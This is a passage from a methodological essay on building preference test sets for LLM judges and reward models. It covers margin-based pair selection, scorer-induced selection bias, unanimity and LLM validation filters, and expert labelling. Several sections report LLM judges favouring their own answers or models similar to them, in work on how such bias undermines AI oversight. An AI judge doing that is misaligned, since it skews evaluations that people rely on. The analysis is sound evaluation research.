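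The model is symmetric in X and S, so the same formulas apply when the pairs are sorted by the expert's strength of preference. The table can therefore also describe four judges of different quality on one test set sorted this way, and show which pairs are useful for telling them apart. The judges with r = 0.8 and r = 0.9 differ by 8 to 10 points on the two middle quarters, by about 4 on the closest pairs and by only 2 on the clearest, where both are nearly perfect. Weak judges are easiest to tell apart on the clearest pairs, where those with r = 0.4 and r = 0.6 differ by 12 points, compared with 2 on the closest pairs.

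This model covers one scorer at a time. Selecting pairs by one scorer's margins usually raises that scorer's agreement more than it raises the other judges' agreement.

### Three judges on the same pairs

*BlenderWorld* tests agents that build scenes in Blender, a 3D modelling program. To choose a judge, Fang and colleagues had three people review each of 150 pairs of scenes, with both scenes in a pair made for the same request. Each pair's label was the majority view (A, B or a tie). The researchers dropped three pairs on which all three reviewers differed, and compared the grades of three LLM judges with the remaining 147 labels.

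They also reported separate results for the 70 of the 147 pairs that had a small gap, meaning the two items' average grades from the three judges differed by less than 10 points out of 100. Subtracting these from the results for all 147 pairs gives the results for the other 77.

| Judge | All 147 pairs | 70 small-gap pairs | Other 77 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 122 (83.0%) | 48 (68.6%) | 74 (96.1%) |
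| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 114 (77.6%) | 41 (58.6%) | 73 (94.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 (76.9%) | 39 (55.7%) | 74 (96.1%) |

GPT-5.6-terra matches nine more labels than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all on small-gap pairs. They match the same number of labels on the 77 large-gap pairs. If Fang and colleagues had kept only the large-gap pairs, three judges would have agreed with about 95% of the labels, leaving no good reason to choose between them.

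The contrast between the columns is probably somewhat exaggerated. The gap is calculated from the judges' own grades, and a wide average gap usually means that all three favoured the same scene, which makes their results on those pairs more alike. Human ties, which are most likely among the small-gap pairs, lower agreement there because they count as labels and a judge matches one only by giving both scenes exactly the same grade. With 70 pairs, each small-gap figure also has a margin of error of about 11 points.

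Pairs with a large quality gap can still show differences between judges. Each judge's grade averages a set of yes-or-no checks on the request and a rating of visual quality. Using the checks alone, Gemini-3.8-Flash matched 60 of the 77 large-gap labels (78%), while GPT-5.6-terra matched 72 (94%). This fits the model, in which clear pairs can distinguish a poor scorer from a good one but can't distinguish between two good scorers.

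### Two cases from writing

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested a reward model that scores prose from 1 to 10. They had trained it on professional writers' edits of AI-generated text. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and produced 20 edited versions of each. For each draft, three of nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit.

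The professional writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time overall and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than 1 point on the ten-point scale. An individual writer preferred the higher-scored version only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above 3 points. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores are well calibrated, which is reasonable in the sense that a bigger gap makes a writer more likely to prefer the higher-scored version. But even at gaps above 3 points, a writer disagreed with the scores one time in five, so a test set made of such pairs would still have many debatable labels.

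LitBench measures the quality gap by votes rather than expert opinion. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, all above the vote threshold, and Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Small open models scored 58% to 66%, and the best reward models trained on similar pairs reached 78%.

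The vote gap alone did not produce clean labels. Small reward models trained without the rule about posting times levelled off at about 65% on the test set, despite having many more training pairs. Without the balancing of lengths, they reached about 70% and strongly favoured the longer story. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that even after filtering, upvotes partly reflect humour, timing and the author's reputation. Their best reward model also did poorly on five writing datasets that Chakrabarty and colleagues had collected, four of them with expert labels. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the others. Those datasets contain mostly AI-generated or edited text, which explains some of the drop. Still, a story can win by a wide margin on Reddit even when a professional editor would see little difference between the two.

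Fein and colleagues also ran the test with the largest margin among the studies here. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, scored them with a trained reward model, and showed readers the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Readers chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. The highest and lowest of 64 normally distributed scores are on average 4.7 standard deviations apart. With a margin that large, the model above gives 56.4% agreement only if r is about 0.05.

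Fein and colleagues present this result as support for their reward model, which seems too favorable a reading. One explanation is that the stories were all about equally good, so readers found it hard to choose even between those with the highest and lowest scores. If so, the reward model gave widely different scores to stories of similar quality. Test-set builders who select pairs by a scorer's margin need to check with people that the margin reflects a difference in quality for the answers they are using.

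### Clean labels and close calls

The best argument for high-margin sets concerns errors in the labels. Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer with probability a, and the label is wrong with probability e, independently of the judge. The judge matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 30% of the labels are wrong, as could easily happen with close pairs, a perfect judge agrees with 70% of them and a judge that is right 80% of the time agrees with 62%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 8. If 5% are wrong, the two judges agree with 95% and 77% of the labels, a difference of 18 points. Close pairs are therefore not very informative about judges unless several experts label each one, which makes them expensive to label.

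High-margin pairs also make a good sanity check. If a judge often fails on pairs that experts find easy, there is little point in testing it on harder ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports such failures on WritingPreferenceBench, where the experts' scores for the two texts in a pair must differ by at least 1 point on a 0–3 scale. Reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while those that write out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. A 1-point gap is not especially wide, and the builders had controlled for length, grammar and factual errors. But the differences were still clear enough to experts that the low accuracy points to a serious weakness in the score-only models.

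Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because judges often have to compare answers of similar quality. Developers often have such pairs when they compare a new model with its predecessor, and during reinforcement learning the answers to be ranked typically come from a single model. In the PowerPoint comparison closest to this situation, with the same model in the same software, agreement was 65.1%. An agreement rate of 87% on pairs with a wide quality gap would be a poor guide to how the judge performs on close pairs.

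Yang and colleagues found something similar for training data when they studied which pairs are worth labelling as a language model learns from preferences in several rounds. They used the model itself to measure the margin between two answers, comparing how much training had raised the probability of each. The model already ranked 63.1% of pairs correctly when they took the widest-margin pair for each prompt, and 55.0% when they took the narrowest. Yet training on the narrow pairs gave better results, and training on the wide ones did worse than training on randomly chosen pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to pairs about which it is already confident. The "correct" labels came from another reward model, which doesn't make careless mistakes as people do, so the advantage of narrow pairs might be smaller with human labels. Similarly, test pairs that every decent judge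 gets right leave little room to detect a better judge.

### Sampling across margins

Test-set builders can avoid most of these problems by choosing pairs with the full range of quality gaps and reporting agreement separately for each gap size. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide a small example in *Chronologic*, a benchmark that tests whether models can write like people of a given background between 1831 and 1930. An LLM judge compares answers, and the results place each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. To check the scale, they chose 90 pairs with a wide range of score gaps, including extra pairs with small gaps. Six readers judged the pairs, with two readers per pair.

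The readers agreed with the scale 68.9% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. Underwood and colleagues caution against reading too much into either figure, because the extra close pairs lower both. They care more about how agreement changes with the gap, since readers should split evenly between two answers with equal scores. They estimate that each difference of 0.1 between two models' scores shifts readers' preferences by about 5 points from an even split. This estimate is more useful than a single agreement rate for deciding whether a lead of 0.03 matters.

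A builder who oversamples a band can still calculate an overall agreement rate by multiplying each band's rate by its share of the original, unselected pairs and adding the results. If Fan and colleagues had taken equal numbers from their four bands, the plain average would have been 65.5%. Weighting the bands by their natural shares (10%, 20%, 27% and 42%) brings it back to 72.4%. This only works if the builder records how many pairs each band had before selection, including any band from which no pairs were kept. Weighting can't correct for close pairs that were never labelled, because their agreement rate is unknown.

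People also agree with each other more often on clear pairs, so human-human agreement has to be interpreted with the size of the gap in mind. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which used an LLM to judge the persuasiveness of arguments, reports that the LLM matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, while individual people agreed with each other on only 56.0%. The LLM's advantage over individual people was slightly smaller on large-gap pairs, which the paper attributes to people being more consistent on them. In the PowerPoint study, two people agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had judged. Those pairs were not limited to wide margins, so comparing this figure with the judge's 87.0% on wide margins does not show that the judge is far better than a person.

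The main difficulty with splitting pairs into bands by quality gap is the number of labels needed. For an agreement rate near 50%, about 100 pairs give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 400. Four bands at the higher precision would need 1,600 labelled pairs, and few expert-labelled sets could include that many. Two or three broad bands are more realistic, with experts spending more of their time on the middle of the range, where the labels are still fairly reliable and good judges differ most.

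## When an automated scorer chooses the test items

Test-set builders who choose pairs by the size of the quality gap usually measure the gap with an LLM judge or a reward model, because having experts rate every candidate pair would cost too much. The scorer's mistakes then influence which pairs experts see. This creates selection bias, so agreement rates on the chosen pairs differ systematically from rates on the original pool, and the size of the difference varies by judge.

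Builders use scorers to choose test items in four ways, and the direction of the bias depends on which one they use:

- **Keeping pairs that the scorer rates far apart.** This raises nearly every judge's agreement rate. The selecting scorer gains most, and judges that make similar mistakes also gain more than others.
- **Keeping pairs on which several judges agree.** If they must all agree with the label, each of them scores 100% on the pairs that remain. Judges similar to them also benefit.
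- **Dropping pairs whose label the scorer disputes.** This removes some wrong labels, along with correct labels that the scorer got wrong. Scores rise, mostly for the scorer and for models with the same weaknesses.
- **Keeping pairs that models get wrong or disagree on.** This lowers scores, and the models used for the selection usually lose most.

### Two equally good judges

Suppose two judges are equally good at predicting expert preference. In the normal model of the previous section, let X be the strength of the experts' preference, and let each judge's score gap have a correlation of 0.6 with it:

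S₁ = 0.6X + 0.8E₁

S₂ = 0.6X + 0.8E₂

The judges' errors, E₁ and E₂, are independent of X and of each other. Each judge agrees with the experts on 70.5% of all pairs. If a builder keeps only the quarter of pairs with the largest margins in judge 1's scores, judge 1 agrees with the experts on about 88% of them and judge 2 on about 76%.

Judge 1 appears 12 points better, but the two figures would be swapped if the builder had used judge 2's scores.

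Part of the rise is the same for both judges, because the kept pairs have larger real differences in quality. Only judge 1 gets the rest. A judge picks the wrong answer when its error opposes and outweighs the real preference. The two partly cancel, so the score gap tends to be small. If X is 1 and E₁ is −1, judge 1's score gap is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign but is close to zero. Dropping the pairs with small gaps therefore drops most of judge 1's mistakes. Judge 2's mistakes also tend to have small gaps in judge 2's scores, but the builder never looked at those scores. In a pool of 1,000 pairs, each judge gets about 295 wrong. The 250 kept pairs include about 30 of judge 1's mistakes and 60 of judge 2's.

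The table adds two more judges. The look-alike is as good as the first two, but its errors correlate at 0.5 with judge 1's. The better judge correlates at 0.8 with expert preference, and its errors are independent of judge 1's. The last two columns show the results when the builder keeps only the pairs judge 1 gets right, or only those it gets wrong.

| Judge | All pairs | Judge 1's widest quarter | Pairs judge 1 gets right | Pairs judge 1 gets wrong |
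|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (the selecting scorer) | 70.5% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge 2 | 70.5% | 76% | 73% | 65% |
| Look-alike | 70.5% | 85% | 81% | 44% |
| Better judge | 79.5% | 85% | 82% | 73% |

The look-alike beats judge 2 by 9 points on the widest quarter, although the two are equally good. The better judge is 9 points ahead of judge 1 on all pairs but 3 points behind it on the widest quarter, so the selection of test items can reverse the ranking of two judges. In the last column, the look-alike is at a disadvantage because it resembles judge 1.

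Real scorers don't follow this model exactly. If a scorer often gives wrong answers a wide margin, for example because it scores long answers too highly, keeping only the wide-margin items raises its accuracy less. But the example only requires a scorer to be more accurate when its margin is wide, and a builder who selects by margin already assumes this.

### Filtering by unanimous agreement

A builder can ask several judges to check each label and keep a pair only if all of them choose the labelled answer. Every judge on the panel then scores 100% on the released pairs, however poor it is. If four judges chose at random, all four would match the label on about one pair in 16, so the builder would keep about 500 of 8,000 pairs. Those four judges would score 100% on the 500 pairs, while a fifth judge that also chose at random would score about 50%.

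Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, used a unanimity filter to build TASTE-BENCH, a set of 502 questions about decisions in software and machine-learning work. Each question shows an AI agent's work up to some point and two possible next steps. The label is the step that led to the better recorded outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol read the agents' records and proposed the questions, and 1,809 of them met the written requirements. A panel of four other models (Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3) then filtered these in two rounds:

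1. Each panel member saw only the two next steps. If all four chose the labelled step, Pan and colleagues dropped the question, because its wording gave the answer away. This left 729 questions.
2. Each panel member saw the full record, including how both attempts had ended. A question stayed only if all four chose the labelled step. This left 502.

The panel's 100% score in the second round is less troubling than it sounds, because its members had seen the outcomes, which the models taking the test do not see. The first round lowers the panel's scores. In one of the four groups of questions, members guessed the labelled step from its wording in 76% to 86% of the proposed questions, but in only 35% to 64% of the released ones.

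Pan and colleagues left the panel members out of the ranking, which avoids the most obvious unfairness. But they included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written the questions, and it came first with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5. Its lead may simply reflect ability, but the software questions came from the work of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the research questions from the work of Claude and DeepSeek models. GPT-5.6 Sol was 10 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the software questions and 2 points behind on the research ones. Models may find decisions from a related model's work easier, or the GPT models may be better at software.

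Two people also reviewed 100 questions after seeing the outcomes. They stated a clear preference in 172 of their 200 judgments, and 170 of these matched the label. This is good evidence for the labels, but leaving out the unclear cases slightly inflates the 98.8% agreement. Counting those cases as failures would give 85%, which is too harsh on the released set because the filters had removed 30 of the 100 questions from it.

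### Dropping labels that an LLM disputes

Instead of a panel, a builder may use one LLM to look for wrong labels and delete the pairs it flags. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured the effect of this filtering on a simpler task than judging answers. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and the label marks which one is meant to be acceptable. This task is useful because two public datasets record every human vote. One has 348 English pairs with about 20 votes each, and the other has 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 votes each.

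Tang and Qu counted a label as unsupported if half or fewer of the voters chose the intended sentence. They found 19 such labels in English and 112 in French. These labels aren't necessarily mistakes, because speakers of different dialects may disagree.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked every pair in two ways. In forced choice, the model picked the more natural of the two sentences. In the rating method, it rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5. A majority vote of the three models' forced choices served as a seventh validator. For comparison, Tang and Qu drew random panels of one, three and five people from the voters. They checked the people and the LLMs against the votes of everyone who was left. The English results were:

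| Who checks the labels | Agreement with the remaining voters' majority | Unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| LLMs, forced choice | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
| LLMs, ratings | 81.2% to 90.1% | 38% to 52% |

The forced-choice LLMs look better than five people when measured by agreement, but they are much worse than one person at finding unsupported labels. This can happen because about 95% of the English labels had majority support. A validator that approved every label would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find no unsupported labels.

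The rating method found more of the unsupported labels but also flagged many good pairs. In both languages, all the LLMs scored below a panel of three people on F1, which balances missed labels against false alarms. The English comparison is uncertain because there were only 19 unsupported labels.

Tang and Qu then tested ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the intended sentence. Before scoring any of these models, they had chosen Gemini's ratings as the main filter. Among the pairs that people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted. The gap was in the same direction for all 70 combinations of model and validator.

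The sentences in one French pair differ only in that one uses *copinages* and the other uses the English loanword *plugs*. The intended word is *copinages*, and 92% of the Quebec voters chose it. Six of the seven LLM validators flagged the pair, and eight of the ten models preferred *plugs*. Deleting the pair would remove a good question that most of the models fail.

Deleting every pair the main filter flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. Some rise is legitimate, because a model should not lose points over a wrong label. But only 85 of the 426 French pairs the filter removed had unsupported labels, and it failed to remove another 27 such pairs. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the French set filtered by Gemini than on one filtered by human votes. On the English set, where the filter removed only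 31 pairs, there was no such difference.

People might also flag difficult pairs, so Tang and Qu ran the same comparison with human flags. Pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. In this comparison, pairs flagged by the main filter were 19.5 points harder, so its flags were tied to the models' failures more closely than one person's flags, but not more closely than the majority's. Pairs flagged by forced choice were 27 to 32 points harder. The evidence for a bias peculiar to LLMs is therefore stronger for forced choice than for the main filter.

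The effects were smaller in a repeat on 756 Dutch pairs, which used a procedure fixed in advance. The flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. Filtering by human ratings gave almost the same average score.

In the English and French tests, at most 2 of the 45 possible pairs of models swapped places in the ranking, so the filter mostly made all ten models look better than they were. However, none of the ten had served as the filter, and there is less reason to expect a stable ranking when a preference test set is used to rank the scorer that selected its items.

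### Two legal test sets

Two groups published legal test sets called LegalRewardBench in the autumn of 2026, and both relied on LLMs for their labels. The October *LegalRewardBench* covers Chinese law and adds a human check. Its builders collected answers from about 30 models and graded them from 0 to 100. A program computed the grades for three tasks, such as reciting a statute. For the other tasks, which supply 86% of the 1,331 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers using criteria written by people with legal training. The builders then paired answers whose grades differed by at least 10%, with the better one in the top half of the grades. One of five law students compared the answers in each pair, and the pair stayed in only if the student also preferred the answer with the higher grade.

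The students' check removes many wrong labels by dropping every pair on which the student noticed that Gemini was wrong. The final label on each remaining pair that Gemini graded is therefore Gemini's own preference, so those grades would score 100% on these pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro is not in the published ranking, but related models are. Gemini 3 Flash came fourth with 83.0%, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.5, so any advantage from belonging to the same model family was not enough to put it first.

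For long writing tasks, the students could also read Gemini's reasons for its grades. In a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another on 96% of the writing pairs but only 65% to 76% of the pairs at the other four task levels, with ties included. Reading the same explanation may have made them agree more often on the writing pairs.

The builders also checked whether judges favour their own answers. They compared how often each judge chose its own answer with how often that answer was labelled better, and the first figure was lower for every judge they list. This is weaker evidence against self-preference than it seems, because mistakes alone can lower that figure. Suppose a strong model's answer is labelled better in 80% of pairs, and the same model, as an unbiased judge, gets 85% of verdicts right. It will choose its own answer in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of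 pairs, 9 points below the labelled rate.

The other set, published in September, comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four models responded to each question using retrieved legal passages, which lacked the answer in half of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into preferences. For example, declining to answer beat attempting an answer when the passages lacked it. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference, and Franzone and colleagues discarded the ties.

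No lawyer checked the resulting preferences. Three other LLMs labelled all the responses again, and 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same, while only 1.2% reversed. The overall figure is high mainly because 957 of the 1,220 pairs depend only on whether the model attempted an answer, which is easy to see, and 99.8% of those preferences stayed the same. By subtraction, only about 164 of the other 263 did, or 62%. These pairs need legal judgement because they depend on whether an answer is faithful, correct or complete.

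The experts' reference answers give GPT-OSS-120B some help with correctness. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among LLMs does not replace review by legal experts. If all four LLMs misread the same rule, their agreement would make the label look more reliable than it is.

### How far judges share their mistakes

The size of the look-alike's advantage depends on how similar the judges' errors are. Simple agreement between two models is a poor measure of this, because accurate models agree often anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. A standard measure called error consistency corrects for this:

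error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

With an observed overlap of 91%, the two models would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to include which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave each option. Nine LLM judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

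This finding concerns a judge's similarity to the model it grades, which is partly a different problem, but it also suggests that related judges will overrate the same answers. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that has continued, today's strongest models would be the most likely to share the mistakes of a strong scorer used to select test items.

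Results are more mixed on a question of taste. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and eight leading LLMs compare the same pairs of chatbot responses, which were almost identical except for the position of an advertisement. The LLMs' preferred positions differed systematically from people's, but the LLMs also agreed little with one another. Even the most consistent LLMs changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the order of the responses was reversed, which by itself keeps agreement low.

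After training on the human preferences, a small model, Qwen3-8B, predicted them better than all eight LLMs did, so the preferences were not just noise. On a task like this, using a scorer to select test items may give most other judges little extra advantage because they share few of its mistakes. Test builders need to measure this overlap in mistakes on their own task, which requires some expert labels on pairs that no scorer has selected.

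### Choosing pairs that models find difficult

Some builders make a test harder by keeping the pairs that a model gets wrong. This is unfair to that model, as the last column of the earlier table shows. JudgeBench has a milder form of the problem because it uses questions that the answer-writing model sometimes gets wrong.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues removed easy examples from language-understanding tests, using 18 different models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change with the choice of filter. The filtered tests also had a higher proportion of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the least certain labels. In smaller experiments with tests that people had written to fool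 a particular model, that model's score tended to fall more than the others'.

Selecting pairs on which two judges disagree can be fairer. Where two judges make the same choice, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair adds nothing to the difference between their agreement rates. If judges A and B disagree on a share d of all pairs, and experts side with A on a share w of those, then

A's agreement rate − B's agreement rate = d × (2w − 1)

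In the earlier example, the better judge and judge 1 disagree on about 34% of pairs, and experts side with the better judge on about 63% of those. The difference between the judges' rates of agreement with experts is therefore 0.34 × (2 × 0.63 − 1), or about 9 points, the same as on all pairs. Having experts label only the disagreements can thus cut their work by about two-thirds without biasing the comparison, as long as the labelled pairs are a random sample of the disagreements.

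Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, choose the largest disagreements instead. They took 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, had them rewritten to reduce contamination, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers, and the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and answers 1 and 2, the discrepancy is

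|(A's score for 1 − A's score for 2) − (B's score for 1 − B's score for 2)|

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3 and reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. For each of the 45 match-ups between reward models, Luo and colleagues kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancies, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4, not a human expert, decided which answer in each pair was better, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into a ranking.

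Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%. These figures are not comparable with ordinary agreement rates. When two reward models prefer different answers, only one can agree with Claude, so the average should be close to 50%, and for these ten models it is 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% means that Claude usually agreed with the other model on the pairs where the two disagreed most sharply, not that the model is worse than chance on ordinary pairs.

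The ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and answers, whereas results varied much more when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. A stable ranking can still be biased, because rescaling by the lowest and highest scores lets a few extreme scores squeeze the rest of a reward model's scores close together. The largest discrepancies would then come mostly from pairs on which the other model has a wide margin, and the two-judge example shows that such pairs favour the other model.

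The ranking by Luo and colleagues also conflicts with the Chinese legal test. On that test, three Skywork V2 reward models scored 71% to 78%, while an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 67%. In the ranking, a version of the older model placed above all three. The different subjects and languages may explain the conflict, but so may the way the pairs were chosen.

Three language-processing researchers checked 200 of the selected pairs. Claude matched their majority vote on 94.5% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.5%. The reward models' disagreements were therefore mostly not close calls for people or strong LLM judges.

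The same check provides some direct evidence that the two LLMs share errors. Claude differed from the researchers' majority on 11 pairs and Gemini on 15, but the LLMs differed from each other on only 10. This implies that both differed from the majority on the same 8 pairs, when unrelated mistakes would have produced fewer than one such pair. The researchers may have been wrong on some of those 8. If the researchers were right, replacing Claude with Gemini as the adjudicator would have left most of Claude's mistakes in place.

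### Ways to limit the bias

The most reliable remedy is to have experts label a random sample of pairs before any scorer filters them. With 100 pairs and an agreement rate near 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is small enough to show that judge 1's 88% does not hold for ordinary pairs. Comparing two judges takes more pairs. If the judges disagree on 38% of pairs, as judges 1 and 2 do, the margin of error on the difference between their agreement rates is about 12 points with 100 pairs and 6 points with 400.

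Expert time is the main requirement. The human check for *LegalRewardBench* took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept. At that rate, labeling 100 pairs once each would take about 42 hours, and the close calls in a random sample need more than one label.

A builder who still wants mostly wide-margin pairs can keep a random few of the others and weight the results by margin band, as in the previous section. Suppose the builder of the two-judge test starts with 1,000 pairs, keeps all 250 in the widest quarter, and keeps one in ten of the other 750. Each of these 75 pairs then counts ten times. Judge 1 agrees with the experts on 88% of the wide-margin pairs and about 64.6% of the others, so its weighted rate is

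(250 × 88% + 10 × 75 × 64.6%) / 1,000 = 70.5%

Judge 2's weighted rate is also 70.5%, so weighting removes the false lead. It also makes the overall rate less precise, because 75 pairs account for three-quarters of the weight. The 325 labels give an overall rate about as precise as 120 labels on random pairs would.

Leaving the selecting scorer out of the comparison takes no expert time, but the builder loses a result for what may be one of the best judges available. It also doesn't remove the look-alike's advantage, which was 9 points in the example. Goel and colleagues similarly criticize leaderboards that exclude their judge from the ranking and assume that this removes the bias. Excluding every model from the selecting scorer's developer would help more, though models from different developers can also share mistakes. The builder could also use scorers from several developers to select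 separate batches of pairs, then test each judge only on batches selected by other developers' scorers. This requires more scoring and enough expert labels for every batch.

Reporting how much the filters removed takes little work. Pan and colleagues, for example, give the number of questions left after each stage. Expert labels on a random sample of the discarded pairs would also show whether those pairs were bad or just difficult.

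Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. For their French set, having three people check the 426 flagged pairs would take 1,278 judgments, compared with 5,079 for the whole set. The 27 unsupported labels the filter missed would remain, so people would also need to check some of the pairs it accepted.

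## How experts label the pairs

Test sets can differ greatly in how experts label the better answer in each pair and in which pairs the builders keep afterwards. Some professionals spend over an hour on a comparison and others under two minutes, and some builders discard a third of the pairs because the labellers disagreed. These decisions affect a judge's agreement rate as much as the original choice of pairs does.

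### Who counts as an expert

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) sets one of the stricter standards for experts. It is OpenAI's test of models on work products such as spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote its tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Other professionals from the same occupations then compared the models' work with a human's.

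Other studies use the word "expert" more loosely. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 102 researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used nine analysts at a financial services company, all with at least a bachelor's degree in business or finance. The six annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) were colleagues who volunteered and were not recruited for their knowledge of the questions.

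Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement, tests candidates first, because a degree or a long career shows that someone knows a field but not that they will read two AI answers carefully. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Candidates work through practice cases, some with known scores and some ambiguous, and the company looks at how thorough their reasoning is. It does not require their answers to match its own. This is sensible, because requiring a match would fill the panel with people who already agree with the builder, and high agreement among them would then mean little.

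Experts also have to be matched to tasks. GDPval does this by occupation, but a field like "science" is too broad for one pool of labellers. Three SciArena authors reviewed 150 votes by outside users and could not judge 17 of them because they did not know the subject. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. Some tasks had no skips, but 22% of the lawyers skipped the summary of a credit agreement. Skipping probably improves the labels, but it leaves the most specialised tasks with the fewest labels.

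### What the experts see and what they may answer

Labellers who know which model wrote an answer may vote based on the model's reputation, so test set builders hide the names. The answer's style can still give the model away. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the content alone, and they acknowledge that graders could sometimes have guessed the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Zhao and colleagues also told the models to write plain text and had GPT-4o, later GPT-4.1, make the formatting consistent. This removes many clues, but the researchers labelling the pairs then judge a slightly different version of each answer from the one a user would see.

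The order of the answers can affect human annotators as well as LLM judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The data cannot rule out another explanation, that better models wrote more of the second answers. Casu and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the order separately for each annotator. They also did not tell the annotators what the study was comparing.

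What a label means depends on the instructions given to the experts. Krumdick and colleagues asked only whether each answer was correct, and counted an answer as wrong if any step was wrong. An answer with sound advice and an arithmetic error therefore fails, although a client might well prefer it to a vague answer with no errors.

Test sets also differ in whether experts can call a tie. Wang and colleagues offered no "equally good" option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Annotators chose from a six-point scale, running from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or marked both answers invalid. The researchers who voted in SciArena could choose a tie or "both bad", and 11% of their votes went to one of these options.

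Ties are a major source of disagreement. In the study by Casu and colleagues, annotators called a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The annotators differed more over how large a difference had to be to count than over which answer was better. Forcing a choice doesn't remove that disagreement, because two people who both see a tie will often pick opposite answers.

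### Comparing answers or scoring them

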